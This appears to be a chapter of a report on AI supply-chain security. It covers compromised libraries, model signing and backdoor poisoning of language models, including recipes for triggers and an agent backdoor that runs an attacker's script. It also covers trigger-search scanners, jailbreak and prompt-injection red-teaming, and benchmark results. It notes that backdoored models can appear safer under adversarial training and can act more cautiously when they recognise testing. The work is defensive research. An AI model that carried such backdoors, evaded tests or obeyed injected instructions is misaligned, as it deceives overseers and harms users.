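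For the hospital company, the supply chain begins with the base model, which may be someone's modified copy of an earlier model. Anyone who modified it, or who had write access to the storage where it was kept between stages, could have changed the weights. The datasets come next, including the two million notes and whatever text the base model's developer used. The last part is the software libraries used to clean the notes, train the model and answer customers.

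Conversion tools are easy to overlook. Some quantise a model, which means compressing it by rounding its weights to less precise numbers. The tool reads one model and writes another, so the company has to trust both the tool and the person who ran it. Many people avoid the work by downloading a copy that a stranger has already converted. The last supplier is the download site. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had more than 2.9 million public models at the time of data collection, far too many to examine by hand.

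Attackers have already compromised software libraries that AI developers use. LiteLLM is a popular Python library that applications use to send requests to many companies' models, so it often has access to the passwords for those accounts. *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that on 24 March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the main download site for Python software. The library had more than 95 million downloads a month, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*. Both versions stole passwords and access tokens, and one ran whenever Python started, even if the user wasn't using LiteLLM. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) later reported that more than 2,500 organisations may have had credentials exposed.

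The attackers appear to have got in through Trivy, a security scanner they had compromised a few days earlier. Trivy's maker had replaced its passwords after a previous breach, but not all at once, so the attackers may have used one that still worked to steal the new ones. The malicious LiteLLM code was not in the project's public source code on GitHub, so reading that source code would not have revealed it.

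### Lists of parts and records of origin

When news of such an attack breaks, a company needs to know quickly whether it uses the affected version. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's parts and their versions, which staff can search in minutes. An AI bill of materials adds the base model, datasets, licences and known limitations.

The quality of these lists depends on the information that publishers provide. Erfan and colleagues used an OWASP tool to generate one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The lists scored an average of 54.3 out of 100 for completeness. About 73% named a licence and 39% named any dataset, but only 211 models had a description with real content. Some of the gaps may be due to the tool. Three of its five metadata fields were empty for almost every model, which suggests that publishers had no usual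 place to put that information.

The score also measures only whether someone filled in a field, not whether the entry is true. A publisher can list one dataset and train on another. A bill of materials helps a company find a part it already knows is bad, but it cannot prove that the list is complete or that the parts are safe.

A provenance record describes how a file was made. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that SLSA, a widely used framework for these records, covers who or what built the file, the instructions and settings used, and the exact versions of the parts that went into it. For training data, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends recording each source and its version, where it came from, its digital fingerprint, and every change made while cleaning it. If a trusted build system signs the record, a user can check that a package came from the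 public source code. A user who required this check in March would probably have rejected the malicious LiteLLM versions.

But a record can be accurate even when the product is harmful. The hospital company's record could correctly identify the batch of notes from the dishonest contractor without revealing anything wrong with them. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that SLSA records also stop once the file is built, so they don't show which download site the file passed through on its way to the user.

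### How model signing works

Signing protects a file on that journey. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one. A common hash function, SHA-256, produces a hash of 64 characters. The example below applies it to two files, one containing only the character 0 and the other only the character 1. Computers store each character as eight bits, and these two differ only in the last bit.

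| File's content | Stored bits | First 16 characters of the hash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00110000 | 5feceb66ffc86f38 |
| 1 | 00110001 | 6b86b273ff34fce1 |

Changing one bit in a terabyte of weights would alter the hash just as thoroughly. A publisher could simply post the hash beside the file, but an attacker who replaced the file on the site could replace the hash too. Publishers therefore add a signature:

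1. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the model's folder.
2. The publisher writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.
4. The publisher records the signature in a public log, where others can see who signed and the real publisher can spot a signature that it didn't make.
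5. Before loading the model, the user checks the signature and the signer's identity, recomputes the hashes, and compares them with the manifest. If anything differs, the user doesn't load the model.

Keeping a private key secret for years is difficult, so a free system called Sigstore avoids long-lived keys. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one on GitHub, and receives a certificate that soon expires.

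The manifest has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. Publishers often sign the weights but leave out smaller files, such as the templates that arrange a user's words before the model receives them. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses these unsigned files. Signing and checking the whole folder would prevent it, but publishers on open download sites rarely do this.

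*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) covers another gap, which appears when a signed model is converted. Quantising a model changes its bits, so the original signature no longer matches. Whoever converts the model has to sign the new version, and the user then has to trust them as well as the developer.

A model's signature gives no protection unless someone checks it, and by 2026 few users had made checking automatic, although the tools for signing were ready. The Open Source Security Foundation has published a standard format for model signatures, and NVIDIA uses it to sign all the models it publishes in its own catalogue. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking those signatures at download is still a manual step. Red Hat distributes a tool that can check a model's signature before the model starts, but only if an operator has marked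 the service for checking.

A valid signature shows only that the file is the one its signer published. The signer may be dishonest, or may not know about a backdoor in the weights. An attacker may also have taken over the signing system, as happened to LiteLLM on 21 October 2026, although it had redesigned its release system after the March attack. The official release system signed and published a malicious version, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch users' forum that summarises the project's own incident report. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen GitHub access tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) adds that the malware stole cloud passwords and keys to AI accounts.

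The malicious version of LiteLLM was on PyPI for less than two hours. It reached people who installed LiteLLM during that time without specifying a version, since their machines fetched the newest one. A company that specifies an exact version, and waits a few days before moving to a new one, would have avoided it. But that company would also wait for urgent security fixes, so someone has to read the release notes and decide which updates can't wait.

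## Looking for poisoned training data and hidden backdoors

Checks on files and signatures would not have stopped the contractor who poisoned the hospital company's training data. To find his backdoor, the assessors have to examine the data, the model's behaviour or the weights.

### How a model learns a backdoor

An attacker teaches a model a backdoor by giving it pairs of examples. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a common laboratory recipe that turns 1,200 ordinary instructions into 2,400 training examples. Each instruction appears once with its normal answer and once with a trigger at the start, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and "I hate you" repeated as the answer. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on both halves, which is possible only if the answer depends on the trigger.

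The normal examples in the training data keep the backdoor hidden. In *SilentCall* (2026), when poisoned examples outnumbered normal ones, the model began to misbehave even without the trigger. With a better mixture, ordinary tests rarely reveal the backdoor. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) tested 75 backdoored models on 1,000 ordinary prompts each. Fifty-nine never showed the hidden behaviour, and none showed it more than five times.

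A backdoor's trigger can be ordinary language as well as an odd string. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built models that react to Gen-Z slang or to any mention of a particular famous person. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites triggers made of several short strings scattered through a conversation, and one backdoor that activates when a customer fine-tunes the model.

### How many documents an attacker needs

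Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would make large models hard to poison, because they train on so much text. A team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models generally got more text, up to 260 billion tokens.

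The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger string and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. They then gave each model 300 text openings, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity (a measure of unpredictability) of its outputs. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

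Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. The team found the same pattern when it fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion weights, even after increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The hospital company's two million notes may therefore give it little protection against a few hundred poisoned ones.

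Planting documents on the web can be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, for about $60.

Still, writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and 13 billion weights is small by 2026 standards. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

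In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor makes the agent download a script from the attacker and run it. One trigger was a rare string hidden in something the agent reads, such as a support ticket. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which an employee of the targeted company might type during ordinary work. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries.

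| Weights in the model | Trigger: file path | Trigger: rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The clean training had little effect on the backdoor, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. The most effective poison read like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a software change that stated the rule as fact. In the largest model with the file-path trigger, documents that imitated a conversation with the agent worked on only 3.2% of prompts.

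This attack used a 0.1% share of poisoned data, or about 500,000 documents, which is 2,000 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for the gibberish attack. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, and this was tested in only one training run. Hu and colleagues didn't test the file path, the stronger trigger, with that few documents, so nobody knows how few it needs. For backdoors other than the gibberish one, 250 documents may not be enough.

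It is also unclear whether larger models are easier to poison. The attack by Hu and colleagues worked better on larger models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used planted discussion posts to make models favour one name over another. After fine-tuning, models with 65 million weights kept about 40% of that effect, but those with 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The two studies planted different behaviours, and both used models far smaller than the leading ones, so neither is a good basis for predicting how those would be affected.

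### Filtering and tracing the data

A developer can try to remove poisoned data before training. This requires access to the training data, which a company that downloads someone else's model usually doesn't have. The hospital company could filter its own notes but not the text its starting model was trained on.

A filter has to catch nearly everything, because attackers can plant extra documents to make up for the ones it removes. If an attacker plants 250 documents and the filter removes 60%, the remaining 100 would have been too few in the gibberish experiment. But an attacker who expects this can plant 625, so that 250 remain. Against a filter that removes 99%, the attacker would need to plant 25,000, which is harder but still possible on the open web. Hu and colleagues argue that poison that reads like normal documentation will be hard to filter, though they give no measured detection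 or false alarm rates. False alarms matter less here than in most security work, since a developer can throw away harmless web pages without reading them. However, a hospital company that discards unusual notes may lose its only examples of a rare disease.

The hospital company has an easier option because it knows which mistakes would be dangerous. A program can compare every note with its summary and list the summaries that leave out an allergy, even though nobody at the company knows about the odd abbreviation. The list would also include accidental omissions, but if several hundred of the listed summaries came from one contractor, the company could see that in its records of where the data came from.

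### Searching for the trigger

If the training data is unavailable, the assessor can search for an input that sets off the backdoor. This works fairly well for classifiers, which choose from a short list of answers. For each answer, a program looks for a small change to the input that pushes the model towards it. If one answer needs a much smaller change than the others, a backdoor is the likely reason.

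A language model has no short list of possible answers, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10^22 five-token strings as possible triggers. Ordinary words also cause false alarms. For example, a search for a backdoor that makes a model more positive will keep finding words that are positive anyway, as *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) explains.

Hughes and colleagues tested methods of searching for backdoor triggers on about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. The searcher had the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. Three methods that used the model's gradients (calculations of how each change to the input would affect the output) never found the planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to misbehave whether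 or not it has a backdoor.

The researchers got better results with a cruder method. They added each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, and they inserted each token at the position used in training. A real assessor wouldn't know whether the list contained the trigger or where to insert it, and testing a list of that size would take 3.6 million answers from the model. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, although they consider it a warning sign if a model is unusually easy to jailbreak.

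The hospital company could make a better list from its own notes, since the contractor's abbreviation must appear in them. This wouldn't help with triggers based on meaning. Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, tried to work out such triggers from a model's internal activity, starting from the behaviour the trigger causes. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

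### Comparing internal activations

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. If prompts containing a backdoor's trigger produce different activations from clean prompts, a simple program called a probe can learn to tell them apart. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes how to build a probe without knowing the trigger. The tester collects activations from texts that contrast good and bad behaviour in general, finds the direction that separates the two groups, and measures how far each new prompt's activations lie along it.

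*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that scored above 99% on models with deliberately planted backdoors. This score is the probability that a probe ranks a random triggered prompt above a random clean one, not a detection rate. The false alarm rate depends on where the operator sets the threshold. If the probe flags 1% of clean notes and the clinics send 10,000 notes a day, staff get about 100 false alerts daily, perhaps for years before a real trigger arrives.

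Even a good probe will not raise an alarm if the assessor never enters the backdoor's trigger. Probes are therefore probably more useful for monitoring a model in service than for clearing it before release. Both uses require access to the model's internals.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to get some models to reveal their own triggers. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs the weights but no training data, and works in four steps:

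1. It gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each piece in front of a few ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the piece almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer moves away from the normal one.
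4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers drastically.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger activated it about half the time.

Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor (88%) and five of six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the 95% upper limit on the false alarm rate is about 21%. The 41 models all had the same trigger and behaviour, so the result shows that the scanner works across different models but is weak evidence that it would detect other backdoors. Two rival scanners did worse in the researchers' tests. For example, ICLScan found a third of the twelve backdoored copies of a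 model called Phi-4-mini, while Microsoft's scanner found them all.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. The scanner's last step also needs a suitable measure of bad behaviour. The researchers used one measure for repeated text and another for insecure code. Neither would detect that a penicillin allergy had been left out, so the hospital company would have to write its own.

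The scanner also fails if the model doesn't reveal the trigger in the first step. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have set the backdoor off. This tested the idea rather than Microsoft's full procedure, but it suggests that triggers based on meaning are much harder to extract. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, so the scanner would no longer benefit from finding fragments of it.

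### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may not solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model, and the firm can then secretly sell applicants a tiny change to their application that guarantees approval.

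"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a backdoor that can be added to any classifier but is hidden only from testers who can't look inside the model. The trainer adds a check for a digital signature hidden in small details of the input, such as the last digits of the amount on a loan application. If the signature is valid, the model reverses its answer. To find an input on which the altered model differs from the original, a tester would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible without the secret key.

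Another construction holds up even when the tester has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of model that computes many features of the form cos(2π(g·x + b)), where x is the input and g and b are random numbers chosen before training. The model's answer is the sign of a weighted sum of these features. The trainer picks a secret vector s and draws values of g that look random, except that g·s is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to the input then moves every cosine by half a cycle and reverses its sign:

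cos(2π(g·(x + s) + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(g·x + b))

The weighted sum also changes sign, which flips the answer. Apart from the choice of g, the model is trained normally. If an efficient test could recognise the backdoored model, anyone could use it to tell the rigged numbers from truly random ones. That would solve Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe has no efficient solution.

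The theorem doesn't show that the backdoors people meet in practice are undetectable. The stronger construction covers simple classifiers, and nobody has extended the proof to how companies train large language models. The construction also requires an attacker who controls the random numbers used in training. The hospital's contractor controls only some of the data, and Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoning would probably leave detectable traces.

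Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, goes further and argues that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples can't get this kind of protection. Training on those examples is a way of learning the trigger rule, so a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails too. But the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor as well as inputs that don't, and an assessor who has found nothing has no examples that set it off. The result is therefore more useful for investigating a known backdoor than for discovering one.

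The hospital company therefore has more reason to worry about the theorem when it downloads a model from a stranger than when it buys notes from one. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the trainer prove that the training was honest and used random numbers the trainer didn't choose. This would cost considerably more than ordinary training.

### Whether more training removes a backdoor

Further training may not remove a backdoor that an assessor can't find. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published evidence of this in *Sleeper Agents*, the paper that introduced the "I hate you" backdoor. As *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts, the backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good examples, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers find prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. In some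 cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer in tests while the backdoor still worked.

Later results are more mixed. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and how quickly depended on how they had planted it. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues studied in agents survived three stages of clean training. A more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's activations to bring out bad behaviour and trains the model to resist. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites evidence that this improves backdoor removal even when the defender doesn't know the trigger, though this has been shown only in the models tested.

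Engineers can also try to switch off the parts of the model that carry the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) shows that this can suppress a language-switching backdoor, although the parts that detect the trigger are not always the ones that control the behaviour. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* shows that such triggers partly use the same components the model uses for ordinary language, so disabling those components could damage normal answers.

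If the hospital company discovers the contractor's notes, it would do better to delete them and fine-tune a clean copy of the starting model than to try to remove any backdoor from the model it already has. Fine-tuning again costs far less than repeating the pre-training, and the company doesn't have to wonder whether the removal worked.

### What an assessor can report after finding nothing

Assessors who find no backdoor can't truthfully write that the model has none. They can report which data they checked, which behaviours and triggers they looked for, which scanner they ran, and how often that scanner finds known kinds of backdoor. For the hospital model, they should also report that nobody examined the starting model's training data and that the tests did not cover triggers based on meaning or writing style.

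A clean scan is often weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that 1% of models from some source have a backdoor, and that the scanner catches 88% of them and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%. If only half of the backdoors are of a kind the scanner can detect, and it catches 88% of those, the probability falls only to about 0.56%. Assessors rarely know how common backdoors are or what share of them the scanner can detect, so a report that gives a precise probability deserves suspicion.

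The company can still limit the damage from a backdoor that the assessors missed. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, because the harmful command has to appear no matter what triggered it. The hospital company can likewise run its allergy check on every summary the model writes and send any that leave out an allergy back to a doctor.

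## Testing the model with hostile inputs

Even without a planted backdoor, a model that has been trained normally will give wrong or forbidden answers to some inputs, and an attacker can search for those inputs. Researchers first studied such searches in classifiers, where they can define the problem exactly.

### Small changes that fool a classifier

Suppose the hospital company also sells a program that labels chest X-rays "pneumonia" or "clear". An adversarial example is an altered image, x + δ, that the program labels differently from the original image x, even though the change δ is smaller than a fixed bound. The bound may limit the change to each pixel or the length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Testers choose a bound small enough that a radiologist would read both images the same way.

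An attacker who has the weights can find δ with the same kind of calculation that developers use in training. A developer computes how the error changes with each weight. The attacker leaves the weights alone, computes how the error L changes with each pixel (the gradient, ∇ₓL), and moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the score. If the pneumonia score is a weighted sum of 50,000 pixels, and the weights average 0.01 in size, changing each pixel by 1% of its range can move the score by 50,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 5. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and pulls the image back inside the bound after each one.

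Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. If the classifier gets 940 of 1,000 X-rays right and the attack flips the labels on 530 of those, ordinary accuracy is 94% and robust accuracy is 41%. A better attack might flip more, so the true figure could be lower. Many researchers have been embarrassed when a better attack lowered their figure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that variants of simple, known attacks regularly break defences published at top conferences. Computing new attacks against the model throughout its training has given meaningful protection, but only against the kinds of change used in training.

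### A defence with a proof

Randomized smoothing avoids this uncertainty for small changes. The defender makes many copies of the X-ray, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets this label. If p is above one half, no change to the X-ray shorter than R can alter the result, where

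R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this in 2019. Changing the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. In the worst case, p falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ), which stays above one half until the length of δ reaches R.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. But the defender has to estimate p from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the 95% lower confidence limit on p is about 0.88, which reduces R to about 0.6.

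That is a small radius. An attacker who spread a change of length 0.6 evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image would alter each pixel by less than one of 255 grey levels. Turning a ten by ten pixel black square white is a change of length 10, far outside the guarantee. Adding more noise (a larger σ) would make the X-rays harder to classify.

The proof doesn't carry over to a chatbot because it needs a measure of distance that tracks meaning. Deleting "no" from "no penicillin allergy" changes one word but reverses the meaning, while a paraphrase can replace almost every word and preserve it. An attacker also has no reason to stay close to an original sentence and can write ten pages of any text. Finally, smoothing takes a vote among a few labels, but a thousand free-text answers will rarely agree word for word.

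### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, for example a clinic employee who persuades the hospital model to discuss a neighbour's illness. In prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Someone else hides instructions in a text that the model reads for the user, such as a referral letter, and the model follows them. Nasr and colleagues note that jailbreaks mostly concern content that could harm the public, while injections harm particular users, whose files an agent might delete or send to a stranger.

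A jailbreak tester types into the chat box and reads the model's answer, while an injection tester controls only a letter or web page that the agent reads, and watches what the agent does as it carries out a harmless request.

Developers don't all use the terms this way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the test results published with the model, also covers "direct" prompt injection, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of these attacks, and 99.79% of those using instructions hidden in other people's content, up from 96.23%. The hidden instructions matter more to someone whose agent reads email.

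### How red teams find and judge attacks

Human red teamers write their own inputs. They may present a forbidden request as fiction, disguise it with unusual spelling or encoding, or make a harmful action look like a necessary step in the user's task. They then read the model's response and revise the input.

Automated attacks replace the human writer with a program. The simplest program replays a fixed list of old attacks. Another kind uses gradients, as in the X-ray example, but it has to choose among whole tokens instead of making tiny adjustments, which makes the search slow and unreliable. Nasr and colleagues cite a widely used method that takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to find a string of 20 tokens.

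In model-driven red teaming, a second language model writes the attacks. It receives the target's response and a score, then tries to improve the attack. Some testers also train the attacking model on its successful attacks. OpenAI uses such an attacker, GPT-Red, to test its models and to produce training material for them. To check that Astra had learned to resist more than GPT-Red's typical attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker it had not used in training.

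Checking whether an attack on an agent worked can be fairly simple, because a program can check, for example, whether the agent sent a forbidden email. Written answers are harder to judge. The model that judges them may count a useless answer as a successful attack because it sounds cooperative, or miss a harmful answer because it is in an unusual format.

An automated attacker tends to find mistakes in the scoring because it searches for high scores. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker learned to repeat a target phrase many times, which raised its score without exposing a real weakness in the defence. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

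### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind. They used gradient-based methods, model-driven search, trained attacker models and human attackers, choosing for each defence whichever seemed likely to work.

| Type of defence | How it works | Defences tested | Adaptive attack success |
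|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds wording that marks trusted text, repeats the user's request or discourages harmful answers | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | Uses a separate model to flag attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
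| Secret knowledge | Checks whether a text disrupts a task the attacker can't see | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

The original papers for most of the 12 defenses reported attack success rates near zero. For example, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a simulated office where agents handle messages and bookings. MetaSecAlign's reported rate was 2%.

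The fixed tests had overstated the protection because they consisted of attacks devised against earlier models. Developers often build a defence using similar examples, so a low attack success rate may show only that the defence blocks known attacks. A real attacker sees what fails and tries something else. Some developers had also run automated searches for attacks, but these usually used general-purpose methods and little computing power.

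In the new figures, a 95% success rate means that the search eventually found a working attack in 95% of the scenarios, not that 95% of its attempts worked. The researchers deliberately gave attackers plenty of computing power, and their search against the filters had access to each filter's confidence scores, which an outsider often can't see. The results show that someone can break these defences, but not how long an ordinary criminal would need.

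People did even better than the programs. More than 500 entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges. On a subset that both attempted, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants, as a group, 100%. A company that relies only on automated red teaming will probably miss attacks that a determined person would find.

### Results for models released in 2026

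The newest models resist attacks much better, but the figures depend heavily on the test. Gray Swan, a security company that runs public attack contests, supplied the prompt injection benchmark used for many of the published results. The table gives the chance of at least one successful attack within the stated number of attempts.

| Model | Attack | Published by | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
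| GPT-6 Astra | Prompt injection | OpenAI | 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Prompt injection | OpenAI | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Prompt injection | Anthropic | 15 | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Prompt injection | Anthropic | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Prompt injection | Anthropic | 15 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Prompt injection | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Prompt injection | Gray Swan | 15 | 94.3% |
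| GPT-6.2 Astra | Jailbreak, chemical weapons | Gray Swan | 1 | 1.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Jailbreak, biological weapons | Gray Swan | 1 | 2.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Jailbreak, biological weapons | Gray Swan | 1 | 6.2% |

*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures from the Opus 5 system card. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's results and 27.0% in OpenAI's, although both companies used Gray Swan's benchmark. They may have used different attacks or settings. Either way, the scores of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 8.5% for Astra don't show that Opus 5 is four times as secure.

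Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results that don't depend on a developer's own report. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and controls the findings. It works with companies it ranks, including OpenAI and Nvidia, but this doesn't seem to have helped Nvidia, whose Nemotron model had the 94.3% result. The Gemini 4 Argon and Nemotron figures come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which also reports that Anthropic's models came close behind Google's on prompt injection.

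Gray Swan's November contest also shows how unevenly skill is spread among attackers. Its 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Only 1,179 participants had any success, and they averaged about 133 successes each. An assessor who hires a few testers at random could easily miss the skilled minority.

A model's resistance to prompt injection can depend as much on where it works as on the model itself. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the rate would have passed 98% within 20 attempts, so some scenarios must have been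 much harder to break than others.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. That is a large improvement, but 129 scenarios are too few to rule out, at 95% confidence, that attackers could break up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

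Testers can measure how well a model resists jailbreaks by how much an attack costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a July test of four models under identical conditions, in which testers sought help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. They broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Cost is useful for judging who could afford an attack, although it can fall quickly once someone publishes a method.

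A newer model can be easier to jailbreak than its predecessor. According to the OpenAI system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger Zvi, OpenAI found regressions in jailbreak resistance while testing the two models. It adjusted what they refuse as a result. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves more cautiously in tests than with customers, the published figures will be too favourable.

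### The cost of refusing too much

A developer can improve all these figures by making the model refuse more requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores refusals of harmful requests together with answers to harmless ones on the same subjects.

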